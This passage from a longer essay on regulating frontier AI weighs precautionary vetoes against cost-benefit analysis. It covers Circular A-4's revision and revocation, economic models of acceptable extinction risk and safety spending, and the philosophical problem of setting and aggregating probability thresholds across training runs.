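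He also thinks precaution gives too little guidance. A regulator preparing for a pandemic has many possible policies and a limited budget. None of the policies rules out the worst case, so maximin gives no basis for choosing between them, and a looser precautionary principle "can say little more than 'Do something!'" This is a fair criticism of precaution on its own, and it also applies to Druzin and colleagues' duty to regulate AI.

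### Numbers with written reasons

Under Phillips-Robins's proposal, an agency would calculate the costs and benefits and also publish a detailed case in words. He does not trust the calculation alone, partly because disasters often follow fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are much more common than a bell curve predicts. If US share prices had followed a bell curve between 1871 and 2021, the worst monthly fall would have been about 15%, but it was 26.4%. An agency that assumed the wrong curve could badly underestimate a catastrophe.

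The opposite danger is that a tiny probability of an enormous loss can dominate the calculation. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. If regulators had placed a high enough value on human survival, that suggestion alone could have justified banning the accelerators. Phillips-Robins recommends giving less weight to speculative estimates and more to what is known about similar cases. When a calculation depends on such an unlikely loss, he wants the agency to show that the policy also makes sense without counting that loss.

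Written reasons would be useful in the running example, because the result depends heavily on the value placed on survival. Phillips-Robins cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction. If that figure replaces the example's $8,000 trillion, the unguarded run's expected loss falls from $8 trillion to $0.6 trillion, and the run has an expected net benefit of $1.4 trillion. The weighted rule would still require the safety measure, which removes $0.54 trillion of expected loss at a cost of $0.3 trillion. But a reader who saw only the final figure would not know that the run would be a very bad project under the higher value.

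An agency required to explain its decision would have to say why it chose one value, how it thinks the model could cause extinction, and why the safety measure should help. Outside experts and members of Congress could then challenge those reasons. The proposal has no rule for when the calculation favours a run and the written case is against it, so officials would still have to use their judgment.

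### The current status of Circular A-4

Phillips-Robins wanted to put these instructions into Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives to federal agencies. In April 2023, OMB published a draft revision of the 2003 original. Hay and Xie (2023) compared the two texts in *Circular A-4*. The draft changed the guidance on uncertainty and on discount rates, which determine how much less a future loss counts than a present one. LawAI, the institute that published Phillips-Robins's paper, asked OMB to go further by covering existential risks explicitly and setting the discount rate for irreversible effects at zero.

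OMB issued the final revision of Circular A-4 in November 2023. In January 2025, the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The economist Viscusi thinks any Republican administration would have revoked the revision because it made regulations more likely to pass a cost-benefit test. He expects that a centrist Democratic administration would also have revoked it, because of how the revision weighted effects on different income groups. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) still saw a case for updating the 2003 version.

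So the 2003 circular is again the guidance for US agencies. Leiserson wrote in *Reforming regulation* in October 2026 that the White House still requires formal cost-benefit analysis for most economically significant regulations. The return to the old text matters for slow-moving dangers because it discounts future losses more heavily than the revision did. At the 2003 circular's standard discount rates of 3% and 7%, a $1 trillion loss fifty years from now counts as about $228 billion or $34 billion today. At the revision's 2% it would count as about $370 billion, and at LawAI's rate of zero it would count in full.

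An agency could still follow much of Phillips-Robins's advice. Under the 2003 text, officials who cannot quantify an important effect should carry out a break-even analysis. For the unguarded run, they would ask whether the risk is above 0.025%. But the circular applies only when an agency writes a regulation, not when a company decides to train a model. The 2025 order also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify ten existing ones to repeal, which makes any new AI safety rule harder to issue, however large its expected benefits.

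### How much safety is enough?

Critics of the weighted rule worry that "cost-effective" can become an excuse for doing very little. A government could require AI companies to publish a safety report each year, call this cost-effective and plausibly claim to have followed Principle 15. Companies bear the cost of a stricter rule and can document it in detail, while the benefit is that a disaster does not happen. Officials under pressure to cut costs can easily choose an undemanding target and meet it cheaply.

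Nothing in the word "cost-effective" rules this out. In the running example, each of these policies is the cheapest way to meet a limit that a government might set:

| Highest chance of extinction allowed | Cheapest way to comply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Train without the safety measure | Nothing |
| 0.01% | Train with the safety measure | $0.3 trillion |
| 0.001% | Do not train | $2 trillion in lost benefits |

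The law therefore gives good guidance on how to reach a level of safety but very little on which level to choose. European officials set the level as a political decision, and Druzin and colleagues do not propose one for AI. Cost-benefit analysis can supply one, the point at which the next improvement in safety would cost more than the loss it prevents. If survival is valued at $8,000 trillion, cutting the risk further from 0.01% to 0.001% would be worth up to $720 billion, compared with up to $54 billion at Posner's value of $600 trillion.

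## What cost-benefit models say about existential risk from AI

Under cost-benefit analysis, the acceptable risk of extinction can be very low, depending on the value assigned to human survival. The $1 million per person in the running example is invented. Economists derive such values from how people respond to ordinary dangers.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,000 more pay. On average, one of them will die as a result, and together they earn an extra $10 million. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, meaning the value of preventing one expected death by slightly reducing many people's risk. No particular worker would agree to die for that amount. US agencies estimate it mainly from wages in risky jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys, as Carl Shulman and Elliott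 Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

At the same value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death from human extinction is worth $100,000 to each person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) points out that this is more than a year's US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The calculation doesn't count people who are not yet born.

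Valuing each person alive at $10 million would make humanity's survival worth $80,000 trillion, ten times the figure in the running example. The break-even risk would fall from 0.025% to 0.0025%. Even the guarded run would fail the weighted rule, because its 0.01% risk would mean an expected loss of $8 trillion against a benefit of $2 trillion. People in poorer countries pay less for safety because they have less money, so $10 million is probably too high for a world average. But a regulator who used that figure, which is ordinary in the United States, would apply the weighted rule more strictly than the running example does.

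The figure may not suit such large dangers. Workers' choices show how much compensation they will accept for taking risks of about 1 in 10,000, but nobody has observed what they would pay to avoid a 10% chance of extinction. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Anyone who thinks, as Hans Jonas did, that humanity's existence matters in itself should treat the sum of individual values as the minimum value of preventing extinction.

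### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how long a society should keep using an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. Society should continue until

*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

Here *c* is a person's yearly consumption, *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing, or utility, it provides, and *u*′(*c*) is the utility added by a little more consumption. The ratio *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for Americans, because a life valued at $10 million with 40 years remaining is worth $250,000 a year, and they consume about $40,000 a year.

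Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, *g*/*δ*, is then 10. A year of life is worth only 6 years of consumption, so society should start using the AI and continue until that value reaches 10. The value rises as consumption grows because richer people gain less from each extra dollar and have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility).

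Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is 67%, so the best policy carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Economists describe the curvature of utility with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, and today's consumption counts as 1, utility in the model is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, when the accumulated risk is about 2%.

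If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. At a 1% risk, logarithmic utility implies that society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones chose both risks only as illustrations, and a regulator would need very good evidence to tell which was closer to the truth.

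Jones also considered a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. The table below gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting if consumption would grow by 2% a year without the AI.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
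| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Because utility has a ceiling, even unlimited consumption would raise it only from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, that gain would justify an existential risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But with future years discounted, ordinary growth would provide half of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

### Does utility have a ceiling?

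The table's low figures depend on utility having an upper limit, which it has only if γ is above 1. Jones shows that if γ is 1 or below, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. He finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses values above 1.

Lashkari points to evidence for lower values of γ. Studies find that when income rises by 1%, the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's model this percentage equals γ plus 1/*v*(*c*), or γ plus about 0.17, so the evidence implies that γ is roughly 0.3 to 0.8. If γ were 0.5, a society facing a 1% yearly risk should never stop using the AI. Utility would eventually grow by 5% a year while the chance of survival shrank by 1% a year, so expected utility would keep rising even as extinction became almost certain.

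The series of a thousand profitable runs had the same defect. That defect seems a good reason to reject the assumption that wealth can increase wellbeing without limit. The evidence on incomes doesn't settle whether it can, because it comes from people with ordinary incomes and is little help in estimating the value of being 55 times richer. Still, Jones's strict results depend on a judgment about the value of great wealth that the available data do not clearly support, and anyone who uses those results should admit this.

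Poorer people also have more reason to accept the risk. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. That person should favour using the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%, which the average American should refuse. A regulator who relies on American values would impose American caution on people who might gain much more from growth.

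### Longer lives and future generations

AI that extended lives would justify far more risk than AI that only made people richer. In the table's last column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra wealth adds little once utility is near its ceiling, but a longer life adds years of wellbeing. Whether AI would cure diseases therefore matters much more to a regulator who accepts the ceiling than how rich it would make people.

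In Jones's model, counting future generations favours caution if AI brings only wealth. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable existential risk for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. The figure approaches zero as the model stops discounting the future, so the calculation then results in a strict veto.

If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk to 91%, because longer lives mean a larger population for the rest of history and the model adds up everyone's wellbeing. Jones gives a simpler version in which the same number of people are born each year, so doubling the length of their lives doubles the population. A planner who adds up wellbeing would accept a 50% chance of extinction in return for that doubling.

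These results assume that people would never live longer without this AI. If safer AI could provide the same longer lives a century later, a planner who cared almost equally about every century would lose little by waiting. The 91% figure is therefore a poor guide to whether society should take the risk now.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, 2025) describes another way that weighing costs and benefits can become too lenient. Families can partly offset the risk of individual deaths by having children, but nothing offsets extinction. So people who expect extinction have a reason to discount the future more heavily and invest less in preventing it. For example, if other dangers carried a 1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the next century, and eliminating the risk from AI would protect much less than it would without those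 dangers.

### How much should society spend on prevention?

In his 2025 study, Jones assumed that society will develop AI and asked how much it should spend on reducing the danger. Society divides its income between consumption and prevention for a period of several years, after which extinction either happens or does not. His baseline uses these assumptions:

- The risk of extinction without prevention is 1%.
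- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The danger comes after ten years.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk and $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. The average rose to 18.4% when Jones gave modest weight to future people, and to 20.7% when he instead let the initial risk go as high as 10%.

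In 33.1% of the simulations, the optimal spending on prevention was zero. This happens when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, either because the risk is very small or because spending does little to reduce it. Optimal spending falls from its baseline level to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

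The average spending levels in Jones's March 2025 paper look too high by his own figures. He calculates that eliminating all the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to count ten years of reduced consumption as if it were one. With the full cost included and the other assumptions unchanged, optimal spending in the baseline case is zero, and prevention is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, optimal spending would be about 8% of GDP.

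So Jones's results support very large spending at a 1% risk less strongly than they first appear to. They do show that the justified level of spending depends heavily on how effective prevention is. His baseline assumes that spending a year of US GDP, about $28 trillion, would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If safety research is much more productive than that, even a small risk would justify a large programme.

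### The case from ordinary government analysis

Shulman and Thornley assume that prevention is far cheaper. They argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and count only disasters that would kill at least five billion people.

The cost-benefit models mainly use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one of these disasters within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

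Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then apply the government's usual method:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the measures would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
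3. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, a rate that strongly favours spending less, reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The benefit still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The paper's preferred estimate of the reduction is 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the department's main value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

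The weakest step is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit the available evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The estimate rests on their judgment rather than on measurement, and it implies that prevention is nearly thirty times more cost-effective than in Jones's baseline.

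Also, at most $10 billion of the programme would go to AI safety and governance, because most of the money would go to protection against pandemics. But on the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by only 0.0016 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. That seems easy to achieve if the risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base policy on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because doing so could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. For example, governments might have to pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that are only slightly dangerous. Shulman and Thornley say that voters would reject such a policy, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Their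 objection also applies to a strict veto that would prohibit valuable technology because of a remote danger.

### The value of waiting

A run can pass the weighted rule today and still be worth postponing. Suppose the developer in the running example is 90% sure that the safety measure cuts the risk to 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it does nothing and leaves the risk at 0.1%. The average risk is 0.019%, so the expected loss is $1.52 trillion. Subtracting this and the measure's $0.3 trillion cost from the $2 trillion benefit leaves a gain of $0.18 trillion, so the rule allows the run.

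Now suppose that a year of testing would show whether the measure works, and that the delay would reduce the value of the run by 5%. The developer would then train only if the measure worked, for a gain of $0.9 trillion before the loss from delay. With a 90% chance that the measure works, and after subtracting that loss, waiting is worth $0.77 trillion, more than four times as much as training immediately. The extra value comes from being able to cancel the run if the measure fails. If extinction were reversible, there would be much less reason to wait, because people could train first and correct the mistake later.

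In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector chooses when to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it strikes, half of the sectors already using the new technology cannot switch back, and each of those suffers damage worth one to five times its output.

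In the model, each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best plan is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to expand as that chance falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

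In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should adopt a better technology more slowly, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future so productive that a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. The planner in the model is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from irreversible harm and the chance to learn.

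In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator can improve on the market by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. The case for this temporary ban would rest entirely on weighing costs against benefits.

The model supports adopting AI slowly more clearly than it supports a halt to training. In the model, the new technology improves whether or not anyone uses it, and society learns about the danger at the same rate either way. The example also concerns damage that an economy survives. A year without disaster would be little evidence about whether superintelligence was safe if nobody had built it, so people would need to learn from research instead.

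Jones's growth model has no option to delay. In a post on *'The AI Dilemma'*, Tom Houlden (2024) added the option to pause and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that pausing was the best choice in some cases. Waiting is less attractive if the world is already dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) show that when a risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero, because growth can bring protective technology sooner and make people more willing to pay for safety.

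### Spending computing power on safety

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines how a laboratory could learn about safety while continuing to develop AI. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory initially uses 50% of its computing power to improve its models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In 18 months its models progress from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. Gan assumes that at this speed there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

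A regulator can take computing power from customers as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during those 18 months. Spending a constant 15% or so of computing power on safety lowers the risk to 58%. Concentrating the safety research at the beginning lowers it to 51% with the same loss to customers and without delaying the models. In the best such plan, safety research starts with more than a third of the computing power and falls back to 5% by the halfway point. If the initial risk is 25%, a front-loaded plan lowers it to 14%.

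Early research is more valuable because its findings protect people from every later danger. Customers also give up less for it, since the early models are weaker and the laboratory has fewer chips.

The regulator can also take computing power away from improving models. This gives safety researchers more time, but it prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous and makes customers wait longer for better ones. Gan finds that the regulator should take the computing power from customers if they would receive more than 63.5% of it once development ends. Otherwise, some should come from improving models. With the 11.5% limit, the choice changes the risk under the best plans by less than one percentage point, but the difference is larger when the regulator can ask customers to give up more.

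Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), calculates the value of a month's pause by multiplying the danger still ahead by the share of it that a month of research removes, then subtracting the danger during the pause. At the start, a month of research removes about 8.6% of the danger ahead and the risk during the pause is about 0.2%, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. A 12-month pause cuts the total risk from 75% to 40%. But Gan chose the speed of learning to produce that reduction, so the result is a consequence of optimism about safety research and can't be used as evidence for it.

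Gan's figures should not reassure anyone about going ahead. At the running example's values, a 51% chance of losing humanity's future would mean an expected loss of $4,080 trillion, and the weighted rule would prohibit development. Gan's regulator cannot prohibit it, because the model requires the laboratory to finish at most a year late, before a rival might overtake it. The regulator can only look for the most cost-effective way to reduce the risk. Even when customers give up six times as much, the lowest risk Gan reports is 14.5%.

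### When weighing and a veto agree

Weighing and a veto lead to the same decision when the risk is high, as in the example run with a 1% or 10% chance of extinction. A company could not change that decision by making its model somewhat more useful.

The agreement is even closer when utility has a ceiling. In Jones's model with γ at 2, no amount of extra consumption can justify a one-time risk above 7.1%. The mean estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 16.2%, is more than twice that, though it also covered permanent disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might choose not to develop AI capable of replacing all human labour if the risk could not be eliminated. This result reverses only if utility is unlimited, and even then the planner would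 pay heavily for safety.

But weighing can allow risks that a supporter of the veto would find appalling. Jones's cautious society, with γ at 2, accepts about a 4% chance of extinction to become 57% richer. With eight billion people alive, that is about 320 million expected deaths. The acceptable risk is far above the running example's 0.025% because Jones compares extinction with a lasting increase in everyone's consumption, while the example run brings only $2 trillion.

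The weighted and categorical rules differ more when AI could also lengthen lives. A society that wouldn't accept a 10% existential risk for any amount of money might accept it for a doubled lifespan, while a categorical rule would forbid it in both cases.

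## How likely a threat must be before the veto applies

A veto on AI training must specify how likely extinction has to be before the veto applies. If a bare possibility is enough, the veto forbids nearly everything. If it requires a minimum probability, its supporters must justify that figure, which is hard to do without considering the downsides of a stricter limit.

### Why a bare possibility is not enough

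Almost any activity has some tiny chance of leading to disaster. For example, nobody can prove that a new spam filter will not start a chain of events that ends in extinction, so Peterson's version of the veto would ban the filter as well as the frontier model.

Carter and Peterson note in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* that many defenders of precaution avoid this result by ignoring sufficiently improbable risks. This cut-off is called *de minimis*, after the legal maxim that courts should not deal with trifles. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced the idea in the 1980s because very many substances can in principle cause cancer. Some food additives, for example, carry a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion.

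Setting a probability limit for a veto doesn't by itself turn the veto into a weighing of costs and benefits. Suppose regulators refuse any run with more than a 0.05% chance of causing extinction. They would allow a guarded run with a 0.01% chance and refuse an unguarded run with a 0.1% chance, whatever its benefits. But if they chose 0.05% because a stricter limit would rule out too many useful models, they weighed costs and benefits once, when they wrote the rule. Supporters of a veto mainly want to stop developers from winning permission by promising greater benefits, and the rule still does that. But supporters can no longer claim that no benefit could ever justify any risk to humanity's survival.

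Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, treats maximin as a formal version of precaution and similarly concludes that people who use the rule must exclude far-fetched scenarios but will struggle to find a principled cutoff.

### Tests for a realistic threat

Gardiner required threats to be "realistic", but he also meant his rule for people who have no reliable probabilities. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that these requirements conflict if "no reliable probabilities" means no probabilities at all, because anyone with enough evidence to call a threat realistic can give it at least a rough probability. Hopster therefore reads the second requirement as covering unclear probabilities, such as a range from 1% to 18% for the collapse of an ice sheet.

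To judge whether a threat is realistic, Hopster would ask:

- whether scientists understand the mechanism that would cause the harm
- whether independent lines of evidence point to it
- how far qualified experts agree
- whether the system is likely to produce surprises
- whether anything similar has happened before.

The fear that 5G phone networks will cause mass illness does not justify precautions, as it has no credible scientific basis. The threat of extinction from superintelligence is more credible because many leading researchers take it seriously and developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. The evidence on mechanism and precedent is weaker, since scientists can study melting ice but nobody has observed a superintelligence. The threat seems realistic enough to justify precautions, though these criteria don't settle whether a model only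 slightly stronger than existing ones would justify them too.

Many supporters of precaution hold that the worse a possible catastrophe is, the less evidence is needed to justify action. Hopster accepts this only for threats that have passed the test of realism. Otherwise, anyone could get a project banned by imagining a terrible enough result.

Carter and Peterson object that people disagree about how bad a harm is. The loss of a salmon species may be a disaster to an environmental agency and a minor matter to a construction company, so they would demand different amounts of evidence. This objection has little force against a veto limited to human extinction, which would kill the company's owners too.

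Their other objection is harder to answer. Suppose regulators estimate that a risk is one in a billion but think there is only a 1% chance the estimate is correct. Multiplying these gives one in 100 billion, so the less the regulators trust their estimate, the safer the project looks. If they instead set separate limits for risk and confidence, a tiny loss of confidence could trigger the veto even when the estimated risk had fallen a great deal.

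Hopster replies that multiplying is correct if regulators apply it to the worst realistic outcome, because weak evidence for that outcome makes it less credible. But the multiplication also leaves out the risk if the estimate is wrong. If that risk is 0.1%, and there is a 99% chance that the estimate is wrong, the overall risk is about 0.099%, nearly twice the 0.05% limit. Doubt about a low estimate then raises the overall risk, as it should. However, regulators can only make this calculation if they have some idea of how high the risk would be if the estimate were wrong.

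### Huw Price's low bar

The title of Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) is a slogan for the idea that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be to matter. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argued that wrongly dismissing a threat to eight billion people would be so harmful that the burden of proof falls mainly on those who want to dismiss it.

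Price looked to other industries for an acceptable level of risk. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, which he thought far too high for a danger to the whole species. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have roughly three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. Price suggested 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI.

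The guarded run in the numerical example is a thousand times more dangerous than Price's bound allows. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction means an expected loss of only $0.8 billion, so the bound would forbid runs that the weighted rule would approve by a wide margin. It would also be almost impossible to show that a new kind of AI met the bound, because it would have no record like the hundreds of millions of flights from which airlines know their accident rate.

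The comparison with aviation doesn't show where the limit should be, either. If an acceptable probability for a plane carrying 200 people were 1 in 10 million, and it fell in proportion to the number of people at risk, the limit for eight billion people would be 1 in 400 trillion. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate unlikely disasters, but it is also the reasoning behind expected loss, so a supporter of the veto who uses it to set a limit is using the weighted rule's method.

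The shuttle example also suggests that a regulator who applies a probability limit should not rely on an estimate from the managers who want to launch. NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The engineers' figure looks much more plausible after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, on a launch that engineers at a supplier had opposed.

### The two skiers

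A probability limit creates another problem when people face several risky choices. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith illustrated it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) with two skiers heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. You believe you may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill an innocent person, and you don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

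Suppose you accept at most a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, and each of two skiers has a 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is almost 8%, so it seems you may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately would avoid this result. Yet if you could kill both skiers with one bullet, that single shot would exceed the limit, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

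AI developers could exploit the same gap. Six runs that each carry a 0.01% risk together carry a risk of about 0.06%, which is over the 0.05% limit. A developer who applied for permission one run at a time would get all six approved, but a regulator would have to refuse a single application for all six.

Defenders of absolute prohibitions must therefore either judge risks separately and let them add up without limit, or judge them together and forbid a sixth run that is no more dangerous than the first.

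### Replies from defenders of absolute rules

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends judging each choice separately. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would prevent more acts of the same kind, so you should not tell a lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. Tarsney infers that such duties apply to one choice at a time, so nobody has to add up the risks of different choices. He treats killing two skiers with one bullet as two choices, provided you could have shot either one alone.

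He admits that this has a strange consequence. If the only available shot would hit both skiers, you face a single choice with an 8% risk and may not fire. You may therefore use one bullet for both only if you could also shoot them separately.

Tarsney's reply works better for lying than for extinction. A duty not to lie may concern your own conduct at a particular moment, but Jonas's duty is to keep humanity in existence, and humanity's survival depends on the whole series of runs.

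Tarsney also tries to show that a limit need not be arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather watch a game. Assume that keeping a promise matters more than any pleasure and that breaking one is worse than any disappointment. Once the chance that you promised reaches 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. You would then have no good reason to choose the game.

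A 50% limit would be far too lax for AI, since a regulator could approve a training run with a 49% chance of causing extinction. Tarsney presents this limit as the minimum caution that rationality requires and lets people argue for stricter limits on other grounds. Supporters of an AI veto would have to use those grounds to justify the much lower limit it needs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes several other replies. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed in 2008 that the limit should apply to the risk each person faces, not to the total. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, because you take only a 4% risk of wronging each one. This doesn't help with AI, since every run endangers the same eight billion people. After six guarded runs, each person has faced a 0.06% risk.

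Lee-Stronach gives absolute duties lexical priority, so that avoiding a violation comes before every other aim, but ignores very small probabilities of violating them. Without that exception, a regulator would have to minimise the chance of extinction no matter what else it had to give up. But the exception means the regulator again needs a cut-off and has to decide which risks to add together before applying that cut-off.

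A more promising approach limits how much benefits can count. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points, however many people are saved, while killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Saving lives could then never justify certainly killing an innocent person, but saving enough of them could justify a risk of up to 10% of killing one.

A ceiling of $4 trillion on the total benefits of AI would produce the 0.05% limit, because $4 trillion is 0.05% of the $8,000 trillion at stake. It would also limit repeated runs. Each guarded run brings $1.7 trillion after paying for the safety measure, so two bring $3.4 trillion. A third could add only $0.6 trillion before reaching the ceiling, less than its expected loss of $0.8 trillion, so the regulator would stop after two.

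This works because the regulator is weighing, with a ceiling on total benefits. As a result, even very good projects count for little once the total is close to the ceiling. Even if the third run would cure most cancers, it would be worth only $0.6 trillion. Anyone who adopts this approach has a reason for the limit, but must defend the claim that everything AI could ever offer is worth no more than $4 trillion.

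### Which decisions to count together

The risky choices in AI development are spread over many years and many companies. Thoma (2022) argues in *Time for caution* that dangers calling for precaution typically build up over time in this way. A precautionary rule will seldom apply if each decision is judged alone, so it has to govern a whole course of action.

Thoma warns that people can easily put off following such a rule. The point at which the total risk becomes unacceptable is usually vague, so one more step never seems to cross it. A precise numerical limit doesn't remove this problem, because nobody can measure the risk from AI accurately enough to distinguish 0.05% from 0.06%.

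People also tend to ignore risks that they have already survived. After five safe runs, a regulator may count only the 0.01% that the next run adds. The earlier risks can no longer hurt anyone, but a regulator who starts from zero before each run will never count enough risk to reach the limit. It makes more sense to count all the runs still to come. With 100 guarded runs ahead, the risk is about 1%, and after 50 safe runs the remaining 50 still carry about 0.5%, ten times the limit.

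Kate Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* applies Thoma's argument to AI. Each decision to develop a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the chance of extinction. A decision-maker who considers one system at a time would probably find that precaution permits it, and might even conclude that its medical and economic benefits require it. Precaution would probably call for restraint if the decision-maker considered all the decisions together. Precaution gives no reason to prefer either approach, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider one system at a time, given their short-term thinking about climate change.

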